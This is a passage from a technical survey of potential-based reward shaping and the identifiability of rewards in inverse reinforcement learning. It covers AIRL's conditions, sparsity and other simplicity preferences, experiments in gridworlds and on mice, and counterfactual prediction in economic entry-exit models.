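*f-IRL* (2020), a related method for learning state-only rewards, reuses the decomposability condition and calls it mild. Cao and colleagues point out that the definition of decomposability leaves the role of actions unclear. In a task with only one action, every state may be linked to every other, yet the agent has no choices that could reveal its reward.

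They replace the definition with an exact requirement. Each action in a state has an average value of Φ over the next states it may lead to. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones for which, in every state, all actions have the same average. In deterministic tasks, this reduces to linking states through actions, as in the corridor.

Random transitions make the requirement harder to meet. Suppose one action always leads to cell 2, while another leads to cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability. A potential that rises by the same amount from each cell to the next has the same average for both actions, even though it is not constant. Cao and colleagues show that the simple linking test still works if the number of linearly independent actions in each state equals the number of possible next states.

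Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different fix. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions to form a matrix P, and require P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to have rank one less than the number of states. But the task with one action shows that this condition isn't sufficient either. If the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, P − I has the required rank, but the behavior still gives no information about the reward. Averaging over actions discards the differences between them that identify the reward.

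Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more useful than the rank condition. They trained the policy inside AIRL with either soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for random behavior, or PPO, which they used without one. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly in three maze tests and two ant tests, while those learned with PPO transferred well, particularly when SAC then trained the policy in the new environment. The researchers' explanation is that the bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the old policy.

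Kang lists four requirements for AIRL's theorem: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, linked states that cover the whole task, and a classifier and policy that have reached their exact optimum. With random transitions, f depends on where the agent lands, but the advantage does not, so the two may never match exactly. A 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues uses the expected next potential, which it estimates with a learned model. Kang explains that this lets f represent the advantage but does not remove other state-only rewards that fit equally well. Cao and colleagues' requirement is still needed to rule those out.

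Even when the exact theorem applies, a small error can have a large effect. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a two-state task in which the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The actions barely affect where the agent goes, so an expert's behavior is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which also depends only on the state. In a new environment where the actions do matter, training on the opposite reward lowers the return by about 4.81.

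Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes transfer to unseen combinations of dynamics and goals as unreliable. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead choose which environments to collect demonstrations in.

### When the designer cares about more than states

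A class of potential-shaping equivalents may not contain a state-only reward. Suppose the corridor robot can walk or sprint to the next cell, and the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for sprinting because it wears out the motor. Both actions start and end in the same cells, so shaping changes their rewards equally. The difference of 0.2 remains in every reward in the class, so none of them is state-only. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar objection to using AIRL in economics, where people's rewards usually depend on their actions.

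Cao and colleagues show that a reward has a state-only equivalent if some potential makes the shaped rewards of all the actions in each state equal. A grid with 100 cells and four directions gives 300 equations in only 100 unknowns, the potentials of the cells, so most rewards that depend on actions have no state-only equivalent. When there are many actions, finding a state-only reward that explains the behavior is therefore some evidence that the original reward was state-only. Finding a sparsest reward is no evidence that the designer wanted a sparse one, because every class has a sparsest member.

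This evidence disappears when there are few actions. The corridor has four equations and, once the goal's potential is set to zero, four unknowns, so every reward has exactly one state-only equivalent that gives no reward after the end. If the designer gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for hitting the wall, the equivalent is about −0.211 in cells 0 and 2 and zero in cells 1 and 3. A reader would think the designer disliked cells 0 and 2. The original is also sparser by count, with two nonzero rewards instead of four.

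The result also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records the agent's last move, a state-only reward can penalize sprinting one step after it happens, with a penalty of 0.2/γ to offset the extra step of discounting. Any reward can then take a state-only form, so the restriction excludes nothing.

By contrast, the rule does better than sparsity for undiscounted step costs. If the reward must depend only on the current state and be zero at the end state, the only member of the class that qualifies is the designer's reward of −1 per move. Count sparsity selected eight other rewards.

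The stricter grades assume that the task has an end state that describes its goal. A thermostat that should keep a room near 20 degrees has no terminal state, so the only terminal-only reward is zero everywhere, which scores all behavior equally. A state-only reward can still be 1 while the temperature is right, or -1 while it is wrong. Cart-pole has terminal states, but they are all failures, so the terminal-only rule expresses the designer's goal of keeping the pole upright only as a penalty for failure.

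## Experiments that try to recover the designer's reward

Researchers cannot identify the designer's reward from behavior alone, so in most experiments they start from a reward they wrote themselves. They hide it, either by adding shaping or by showing an algorithm only an agent's behavior, and then compare the algorithm's output with the original. The test is informative only if the algorithm could have returned a different reward, such as an advantage-like one or a bonus for reaching a doorway.

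### Undoing shaping in a gridworld

Jenner and Gleave came closest to testing the sparsity proposal directly, although their aim was to make learned rewards readable, so that people could spot errors before training an agent on them. Their method only requires being able to evaluate the reward. It computes the average loss of the shaped reward over many transitions and adjusts the potential by gradient descent to lower it.

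Their sparsity and smoothness cost functions each had an L1 and a logarithmic version. They think a reward is readable if it scores low on either cost function, though a reward can also be readable without doing so. They suggest showing users the best reward under each.

The Goal task is the 10 × 10 grid from earlier, with a reward of 1 in one corner. The researchers shaped this reward in three ways: with the number of steps to the goal, the negative of that number, and random potentials. Minimizing L1 gave a reward close to the original each time.

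These three successes are only one piece of evidence for sparsity. All the shaped versions belong to the same class, and the L1 cost is convex in the potentials, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the class has a single reward that minimizes this cost, a working optimizer must find it from any starting point. The three shapings therefore test the optimizer, and only the choice of original reward, which here is zero almost everywhere, tests the preference for sparsity.

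The search could have returned the advantage-like reward, because each cell had its own adjustable potential. But that reward is a weak rival in an open grid, where there are many ways to waste a move. Suppose that entering the goal gives 1 and ends the episode, and that the agent can stay put as well as move in four directions. The corner has two entrances, so the designer's reward has a total size of 2. The total for the advantage-like reward depends on γ:

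| γ | Designer's reward | Advantage-like reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 22.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 4.55 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0.49 |

The order reverses at a discount factor γ of about 0.996, so the same grid with a higher γ would have been a much harder test. The grid also has no narrow passage, so a doorway bonus was not a possible alternative.

The Path task is more informative because its original reward is dense, encouraging the agent to follow a diagonal path to the goal. Minimizing L1 again gave a reward similar to the original, which has a fairly high L1 cost but a lower one than the shaped versions. The logarithmic cost gave a slightly less symmetric result. Jenner and Gleave show these results in heatmaps and report no distances, so readers must judge the similarity by eye. Still, this task shows that a preference for small rewards can sometimes lead back to a reward that is not sparse.

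### Learned rewards and mountain car

Jenner and Gleave also trained reward models on artificial data from both grids, using one method that learns from comparisons between clips and another, AIRL, that learns from an expert's demonstrations. After minimization, the rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy, although the goal tended to stand out somewhat more. AIRL's rewards were even further from the true rewards.

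The same optimizer had already removed exact shaping, so the researchers concluded that the models had learned something other than a shaped copy of the true reward. This inference is reasonable, and it shows a limit of the sparsity proposal, which cannot recover the intended reward if the learned reward belongs to the wrong shaping class.

Their last task was mountain car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. They shaped the true reward with two linear potentials and a more complex one. With the logarithmic costs, the search removed the linear shapings exactly, up to a constant. It considerably simplified the reward shaped with the complex potential but did not fully recover the original, and L1 seemed to do worse on that reward. As with state-only rewards, the constant can change how a person would naturally interpret the reward.

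Rewards learned from artificial preferences also became simpler, though some noise remained. The improvement was greatest when the researchers had shaped the true reward with the optimal value function before generating the preferences, to imitate people who reward progress. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

The choice of sample and potentials complicates these results. Jenner and Gleave measured the cost on transitions from expert runs, the same kind that they plotted. As in the corridor, the advantage-like reward is zero on all the moves of an optimal expert, so a search over all potentials should select it over the true reward. But in some cases they allowed only linear potentials, which rule out the optimal value function unless it is linear. This restriction may partly explain why the search recovered the true reward.

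Jenner and Gleave list other limits. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original learned reward may not behave as the simplified version suggests. The class of shaping-equivalent rewards may also be too small, because users rarely need two rewards to be equivalent under all possible dynamics. Their cost functions suit the plots they used, and other ways of displaying a reward might need different ones.

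### Penalizing the size of state-only rewards

The preference for small rewards predates this work. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes a method that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Among all rewards under which an expert's policy is optimal, the method favors those that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and it subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of absolute rewards. One of Ng and Russell's test rewards was nonzero in only one state.

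The method cannot rely on the penalty alone, because the sparsest reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, calculate the value of λ above which the method returns this zero reward, and suggest searching just below it for the simplest reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats sparse rewards more generally as a problem, since they may fail to separate good demonstrators from bad ones. The danger is smaller within a shaping class, which contains the zero reward only if all actions in each state are equally good.

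Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid in which 10% of moves went in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional, and it led to the same best action in 94% of cells. In a second test, an agent in a 48 × 48 grid chased a single rewarded cell, which moved whenever the agent reached it. The researchers told the algorithm when each of the rewarded cell's 48 moves took place. For every stretch between those moves, the cell with the highest estimated reward was the correct one.

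In the second test, the true reward has exactly the form that the penalty favors. Both tests also allow only rewards that depend on the state alone, which excludes advantage-like rewards and doorway bonuses. Each test uses a single λ, with no comparison at λ = 0, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did compare two ways of limiting size. Their grid has 36 cells, and the expert's reward is 0.5 in two of them and zero in the rest. Safety rules limit how much time the agent can spend in two rectangular areas. The algorithm had to find a state-only reward that explained the expert's behavior, subject to one of two bounds:

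- The 1-norm, or sum of absolute rewards, is at most 1.
- The 2-norm, or square root of the sum of squared rewards, is at most 1/√2.

The researchers drew 10 datasets each of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 expert runs, with 10,000 steps per run. They measured the distance between the recovered reward and the expert's, ignoring any added constant. The 1-norm bound gave much smaller errors, whether or not the algorithm took the safety rules into account. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to sparsity, because a 1-norm bound tends to set small rewards to zero.

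The comparison is fair in that both bounds match the size of the true reward (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1/√2). But the true reward is zero in 34 of 36 cells, and a 1-norm bound should help to recover a reward like that. Repeating the test with a reward that varies gradually across the grid would show whether the benefit depends on the true reward being sparse.

The result also gives little evidence about which reward in a shaping class is the intended one. When rewards depend only on the state, shaping can do almost nothing except add a constant, which the error measure ignores. The bound mainly accounts for noise in the data and extra reward in the restricted areas. That extra reward doesn't change the expert's behavior once a safety limit is binding.

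In another experiment, the algorithm knew the expert's behavior exactly and had no bound on the reward's size. It recovered the expert's reward almost perfectly when rewards were allowed only in the 20 cells along the edge of the grid, and with a small error when they were allowed in all 36 cells. When the researchers lifted the safety limits, an agent trained on the 36-cell reward lost about 0.0017 in return, while an agent trained on the edge-only reward lost practically nothing. Knowing where rewards could occur was enough to recover the reward here, without a preference for sparse rewards.

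### Few changes instead of few rewards

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps and whose reward function may change at any step. The agent's choices follow the exponential model from earlier. Each choice of potentials over time gives a sequence of rewards that explains the same behavior, and the researchers look for the sequence with the fewest changes.

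Their algorithm works backward:

1. Find the longest final stretch of time that a single reward function can explain. Each attempt requires solving a set of linear equations, and repeated halving locates the start of the stretch.
2. Treat the beginning of that stretch as the new end, and repeat until the first step.

Making each stretch of time as long as a single reward function can explain gives an exact answer in polynomial time, whereas minimizing the number of nonzero rewards is NP-hard. The method works because the stretches are ordered in time. If no single reward function can explain a longer final stretch, every other solution must also have a change at that point or later, so the method never adds unnecessary changes.

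The argument requires that the values chosen for one stretch never shorten the stretch before it. Shaping guarantees this because, if the value at the end of a stretch changes, adding the same change as a potential at every step offsets it and keeps the reward function constant over time. The paper's printed proof adjusts only the last step, which would make the reward function vary over time, but adjusting every step preserves the result.

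The advantage-like reward was a possible answer here, but it would have done badly because an agent's best choices, and so its advantages, usually change as the deadline approaches. Even a fixed potential adds a change to the reward, because the potential has to drop to zero at the deadline. A preference for rewards with few changes over time can therefore favor a designer's constant reward over its shaped versions, although they all tie when there is no deadline.

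Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10 generated problems, each on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five changes in the reward. The rewards were dense, with a random number for every action in every cell. The score was 1 for a perfect match between the true and estimated stretches, and about 0 for guessing.

Given the exact policy or 8 million runs, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. With 1 million runs it found 3.5 changes on average and scored 0.73, and with 200,000 runs it found 1.1 and scored 0.39. When data are limited, the preference for simplicity makes the algorithm miss real changes. The score measures only the timing of the changes, not whether the algorithm recovered the reward values. The researchers had also designed the true rewards to change rarely.

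They also tested whether learned rewards transfer to new environments, this time assuming that every reward in the sequence is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps. The true reward combined two maps, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, with weights that drifted over time. After learning in an open grid, the algorithm had to predict an agent's behavior in one grid with added barriers and another with "sticky" cells, where the agent often failed to move. Values closer to zero in the table are better.

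| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward made of few maps | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Single constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The recovered reward did almost as well as the true one. But the earlier method received far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many, and the true reward again had the assumed structure. These transfer results support the few-maps assumption, not a preference for few changes or few nonzero rewards.

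### Reward maps from mice

In animal studies, researchers do not write the reward, but they also have no original to compare their results with. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analyzed the behavior of ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. The model assumes that a mouse pursues one of three goals at a time, each with its own reward function, and penalizes frequent switching between them. The recovered goals looked like seeking water, returning home and exploring.

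The model predicted unseen moves better than an earlier method, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73. But all members of a shaping class predict the same moves, so this score cannot be used to choose among them. The penalty also applies to changes of goal and does not constrain the size or number of the rewards.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares its inferred maps with a "perfect" map that the researchers drew by hand. For water seeking, this map has a peak of 1 at the water port. The inferred maps matched it well, and they also matched maps from an earlier study, which the paper calls the ground truth. However, the hand-drawn map reflects what the researchers thought a thirsty mouse should want, so it can't provide independent evidence that the mouse's own reward is concentrated at the port.

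In experiments with pairs of mice, both mice had to go to the same zone to get a reward, and in many pairs one led while the other followed. *MA-UITD* (2026) calls the problem of inferring their rewards severely underconstrained without prior knowledge, so it allows rewards to depend only on the mice's positions and the distance between them. It inferred much higher rewards for followers when they were close to their partner. Followers may like company, but staying close to the leader is also a good way to reach the shared zone. The inferred reward may therefore resemble a doorway bonus, which rewards a means of reaching the goal.

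Brain measurements could provide a check on inferred rewards that does not depend on behavior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from freely exploring mice and found a correlation of about 0.3 with their measured dopamine levels, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The correlation also leaves unclear which member of a shaping class the brain represents. Neuroscientists often interpret dopamine as a prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward shaped by a value function. On that interpretation, a close match with dopamine would point to an advantage-like reward.

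### A test that sparsity could fail

Apart from the Path task, nearly all the known true rewards in these experiments had the structure that the method favors. A small change to the Goal task would make it much harder. Suppose the designer gives −1 for every move, including the last, with γ = 0.99 and the same five actions. The designer's reward then has an L1 norm of 495, compared with 450 for the advantage-like reward. Shaping can also produce an equivalent reward that is zero except for a bonus of 99 at each of the two entrances to the goal, with an L1 norm of 198. Minimizing L1 should therefore miss the designer's reward, while minimizing the smoothness cost should recover it. Using the earlier room with one door would add a doorway bonus as another rival.

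Observing an expert in new environments can rule out some rival rewards, but only those attached to actions regardless of the outcome. Villin and colleagues let an algorithm choose among 100 random mazes to learn about an expert's reward. It did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If the layout was otherwise open, the expert moved at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward. An expert with an advantage-like reward attached to actions would have kept choosing the moves that used to lead to the goal. If rewards depend on the transition, including the state the action leads to, no choice of maze can separate the members of a shaping class.

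The missing evidence has to come from designers. Researchers could collect rewards that people wrote for real tasks before hearing of the sparsity proposal, shape each one at random and record how often each rule recovers the original. They should test L2, smoothness and the state-only restriction as well as the count and L1, and include some tasks with narrow passages, step costs and discount factors close to 1. This would only test whether sparsity recovers the reward a designer wrote. To learn which reward the designer intended, researchers could show designers several equivalent rewards, without identifying the original, and ask which best describes what they wanted.

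## When the choice of reward changes what an agent does

The shaping theorem holds for any dynamics. If an engineer stores a reward as R(s, a, s′) and keeps the discount factor fixed, they can add walls to the corridor, make the floor slippery or rewire the controls, and all the rewards in the shaping class will still lead to the same best behavior as each other.

This holds for new transitions only if the reward is correct for them. Suppose the engineer adds a slide from cell 1 directly to the goal. Its advantage-like reward has to be 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the engineer has only a table of the eight old transitions and enters 0 for the new one, the agent has no reason to prefer the slide, because every step of the walk also gives 0. A rule that gives 1 for entering the goal already applies to the slide, so the engineer doesn't have to calculate anything.

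The choice of reward can change behavior if the engineer changes the discount factor, leaves the next state out of the reward or stops training early.

### A different discount factor

Suppose the designer shapes a reward at discount factor γ, but the agent then learns with γ′. The shaped reward can be written as

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = R + [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′).

The term γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is ordinary shaping at discount γ′, so it doesn't change the best policy. But every move also earns an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), except a move that ends the episode, because the potential is zero there.

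At γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 turns the corridor's step cost of 1 into a goal bonus of 9. If the agent optimizes this bonus at γ′ = 1, the shaping has added (0.9 − 1) × (−10) = 1 to the reward for every move before the last, which cancels the step cost. An agent then collects 9 whether it walks straight from cell 0 to the goal or first goes back and forth a hundred times. Under the step cost, the totals for these two paths are −4 and −204, so the shortest path is still best.

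For any γ′ below 1, the goal bonus and the step cost still make the same decisions optimal, because a goal bonus of any size is then equivalent to some step cost. The advantage-like reward instead preserves the decisions that were optimal at the old discount factor.

The earlier robot can follow a safe route of 20 moves or gamble on a single move that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a trap. With a penalty of 1 per move, the gamble is better at γ = 0.9 and the safe route is better at 0.99. An advantage-like reward calculated at 0.9 gives the gamble an average reward of 0. If the robot can't turn back, the first step of the safe route gets −3.28, and all later rewards on both routes are 0. The robot therefore gambles at any discount factor, even if a designer raises it to make the robot plan further ahead. The penalty per move and the bonus of 9 both favor the safe route at 0.99.

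A mismatch between discount factors can also stop the agent from finishing. Suppose the designer shapes the corridor's goal reward of 1 with a potential of 2 in cells 0 to 3 at γ = 0.99, and the agent learns with γ′ = 0.9. Every move that doesn't end the episode then carries an extra 0.09 × 2 = 0.18. Wandering forever is worth 1.8 and entering the goal from cell 3 is worth 1, so the agent stays out. Knox and colleagues found the same kind of bias against ending an episode in some learned advantage functions.

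### Swapping the buttons

Suppose the agent moves through the corridor by pressing two buttons, "left" and "right," and the engineer stores the advantage-like reward in action form. A technician then swaps the wires, so that "right" moves the agent left. The stored reward still gives 0 for "right," the highest reward available. An agent trained on it walks away from the goal and pushes against the wall forever.

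The cause is similar to the discount mismatch. A shaped reward in action form contains the average of γΦ(s′) under the old dynamics. Under new dynamics, it therefore carries an extra reward of

γ × (old average of Φ(s′) − new average of Φ(s′)).

For pressing "right" in cell 2, this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.171, which cancels the 0.171 penalty the agent should receive for moving left.

The goal reward still works after the swap if it is attached to an outcome. A reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal depends only on the current state, so the agent learns what its actions now do and walks to the goal. But the engineer could have written the goal reward as 1 for pressing "right" in cell 3, which has only one nonzero value and works in the original corridor. After the swap, the agent collects 1 by pressing "right" in cell 3, lands in cell 2, presses "left" to return and repeats this forever,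 for a return of about 5.26. Pressing "left" in cell 3 would take it into the goal but earn no reward. A sparse reward can therefore fail under new dynamics if it is attached to an action instead of a result.

### Firms that enter and leave a market

Economists have studied the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer the payoffs of firms or people from their choices over time. They often want to predict how those firms or people would respond to a new policy, so it matters which of the equivalent payoffs the economist picks.

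*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) considers a firm that decides each period whether to be active. The firm pays a cost to enter, pays a fixed cost while active and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Its choices alone do not determine these three amounts separately. Most applications set the scrap value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero instead.

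*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calculates the effects of these conventions in an example where the true payoffs are known. Setting the scrap value to zero makes the payoff of inactivity zero in every state. The discount factor is 0.95, and the chances of entry in the table are for periods of low demand.

| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
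|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Payoff for leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoff for staying, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of entry | 72.99% | 72.99% | 72.99% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.33% | 80.33% | 80.33% |
| Chance if entry costs fall by 10% | 80.33% | 72.53% | 99.81% |

The three sets of payoffs differ only by shaping. If a firm that was active in the previous period has a potential of 10, the true payoffs become those in the second column of numbers. For example, the payoff for entering becomes −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. A potential of −110 instead produces the third column.

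All three versions fit the observed choices and correctly predict the effect of a fixed subsidy, because adding the same amount to equivalent rewards keeps them equivalent. A percentage change breaks the equivalence because it changes the entry cost by a different amount in each version. Cutting the true entry cost by 10% saves the firm 0.9. In the version with no scrap value, entering appears to pay the firm 0.5, so the same policy reduces that payment by 0.05 and the predicted chance of entry falls. In the version with no fixed cost, the policy saves the firm 11.35, and the model predicts that nearly every firm enters.

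Changes in dynamics are harmless only if they don't affect the average potential of the next state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also changed how demand fluctuates, and all three versions predicted the same new chance of entry, 86.97%, because the potential depends only on whether the firm was active, which demand doesn't directly affect. But if a new permit system let only half of all attempted entries succeed, then by the formula for the extra reward, the version with no scrap value would overstate the payoff of trying to enter by 4.75, and the version with no fixed cost would understate it by 52.25.

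The same problem can arise when a firm's scrap value depends on the price of its land, because the potential that sets the scrap value to zero then depends on that price too. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that data on choices can't determine how firms would respond if land prices began to fluctuate differently. In their numerical examples, setting one of the payoffs to zero produced errors large enough to reverse the sign of some predicted effects.

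Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested such a convention on data about American farmland. An earlier model of whether landowners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. The researchers added resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the value function because choices alone don't determine it, and rejected the zeros. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite effects from a rise in replanting costs similar to a fertilizer tax. The test relies on further assumptions about land markets, but it shows that a convention can fit past behavior and still change the answer to a practical question.

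Later work has turned to finding ranges of possible answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choice data determine an exact answer for only a narrow set of policy questions.

### Watching experts in different environments

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover an action-form reward, up to an added constant, from two experts who share it if their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. The experts must follow the exponential choice model described earlier, and the observer must know their policies exactly.

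The swapped buttons provide an example. Suppose two action-form rewards fit an expert before the swap and another after it. The difference between the rewards must be a shaping term in the original corridor, with some potential Φ, and also in the rewired one, with some potential Ψ. For a cell s with l on its left and r on its right, the two buttons give

Φ(s) − γΦ(l) = Ψ(s) − γΨ(r) for "left," and

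Φ(s) − γΦ(r) = Ψ(s) − γΨ(l) for "right."

Subtracting the equations shows that Φ + Ψ has the same value at l and r for every cell. At the wall, l is cell 0 itself, so the sum is constant throughout the corridor, as in the argument for state-only rewards. Adding the equations shows that Φ − Ψ in each cell equals γ times the average of its values at l and r. This difference is zero at the goal, where both buttons leave the agent in place, so for γ below 1 it is zero everywhere. Φ and Ψ are therefore the same constant, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

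Suppose the designer gave a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and the observer fixes the reward after the episode ends at zero. With γ = 0.9, the only action-form reward that fits both experts is −1/9 for every button press. The observer would have found the same reward if the designer had written a step cost of 1/9. By watching the agent before and after the swap, the observer can rule out the advantage-like reward but can't distinguish a goal bonus from a step cost.

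Observing two experts with different discount factors can distinguish a goal bonus from a step cost. A goal bonus of 1 produces the same choices as a step cost of 1/9 at γ = 0.9, but the equivalent step cost at γ = 0.8 is 1/4. A real step cost would be the same for both experts. An observer has to compare how often the experts make mistakes, so this test would fail if both always walked straight to the goal.

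Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into a test that a computer can run. They write the equations for both experts as one matrix, with two unknown values for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is one less than the number of unknowns. The corridor with its resting place at the goal has 10 unknowns, so the rank must be 9. If the experts differ only in their discount factor, the test reduces to the condition for recovering a state-only reward from one expert, which the corridor meets because of its wall.

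The matrix had the required rank in all 100 randomly generated tasks, each with 18 states and five actions. The researchers also recovered an action-dependent reward, up to a constant, in a 10 × 10 grid. They did this both with two experts that had different amounts of random movement and with two that had different discount factors.

No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. If the corridor has weather, for example, a bonus for sunny days never affects which button the agent should press, so no expert can reveal whether the bonus exists. But the observer may not need to know. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from two experts is certain to work in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. In a grid with changing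 wind, experts in four wind patterns were enough to predict the best behavior in new ones, although the reward remained unidentified.

An observer who can design the environments may need only a few to infer an agent's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for this case and shows that the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

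These results become weaker with limited data. In the two-state task from earlier, where the opposite of the true reward also fits the expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second expert whose action in one state has a slightly larger effect on which state comes next. The rank test then succeeds, however small the difference. But both experts remain nearly optimal under the opposite reward, so a small error in estimating their behavior could lead the observer to choose that reward.

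They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and those that fit the other expert form another. The surfaces always share the direction that adds a constant to every reward. The second principal angle, θ, measures how sharply they separate in the remaining directions. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most

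ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ depend on the task and on the model of the experts' randomness. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The constants can also make the bound very loose, so it is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the actual loss.

Their experiments used a grid with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other. They varied the wind's strength and collected between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned rewards then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped effects, a case close to the swapped buttons. For a single expert, the researchers prove that a learned reward can still transfer approximately to environments with similar dynamics.

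### Before learning has finished

Even with the same dynamics and discount factor, two members of a shaping class can produce different behavior while the agent is still learning. Wiewiora proved an equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values. It covers the agent's choices as well as its updates, provided those choices depend only on differences between Q-values, as they do in most common exploration methods.

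This explains why a goal bonus and a step cost can make an agent learn at different rates. At γ = 0.9, learning from a bonus of 9 with initial Q-values of zero is equivalent to learning from a step cost of 1 with initial Q-values of −10. In both cases, the Q-values stay the same until the agent first reaches the goal, so it has nothing to guide it. If it learns from the step cost with initial values of zero, each action it tries immediately looks worse than untried ones, so it explores more systematically. Wiewiora cites earlier results that finding the goal can take exponential time when the initial values are too low, but only polynomial time in deterministic tasks when they are optimistic.

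The advantage-like reward is also sensitive to the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal, although its performance took longer to stabilize. With initial values of −1 or 1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. Under this reward, optimal actions are worth 0. An agent that starts at −1 tends to repeat the first action it tries, because even a poor action looks better than −1. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action, perhaps many times, before the best one stands out.

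Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, which shifts the rewards for ordinary moves to match the initial values. In a second grid test, they based the potential on the distance to the goal and tried initial values of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward for reaching the goal, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial values. With a penalty for each step, the matching shift sometimes failed. It required a large negative potential, which produced a large bonus whenever an episode ended, even if the agent had just run out of time. Some agents learned to return to the place where time had run out.

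There is a limit to how much shaping can help some learning algorithms. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) studies agents that maximize their average reward in a task that never ends. It defines the cost of a trip between two states as the total amount by which the agent's rewards along the way fall short of the highest possible reward. The maximum expected hitting cost is the highest expected cost of a trip between any two states when the agent minimizes the expected cost of each trip. An upper bound on the reward that the algorithm UCRL2 loses while learning grows with this number.

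Shaping can at most halve or double the maximum cost of travelling from one state to another. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that this is because shaping does not change the total reward around a loop. If shaping lowers the cost of the trip from s to s′, it raises the cost of the return trip by the same amount. The round trip costs at least as much as the original one-way trip, so after shaping, one of the two directions must still cost at least half of the original maximum. Applying the same argument to the reverse change shows that shaping can't more than double the maximum. In Dai and Walter's two-state example, the trips cost 2.2 and 2, and the best potential makes both cost 2.1.

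The bound requires that rewards stay within a fixed range, the maximum cost is finite, and the best average reward is below the highest possible reward. It applies to a guarantee for an algorithm that deliberately tries actions it knows little about. The Q-learning agents in Müller and Kudenko's grids chose a random action 5% of the time and otherwise the one that looked best, so unsuitable initial values could mislead them for far longer.

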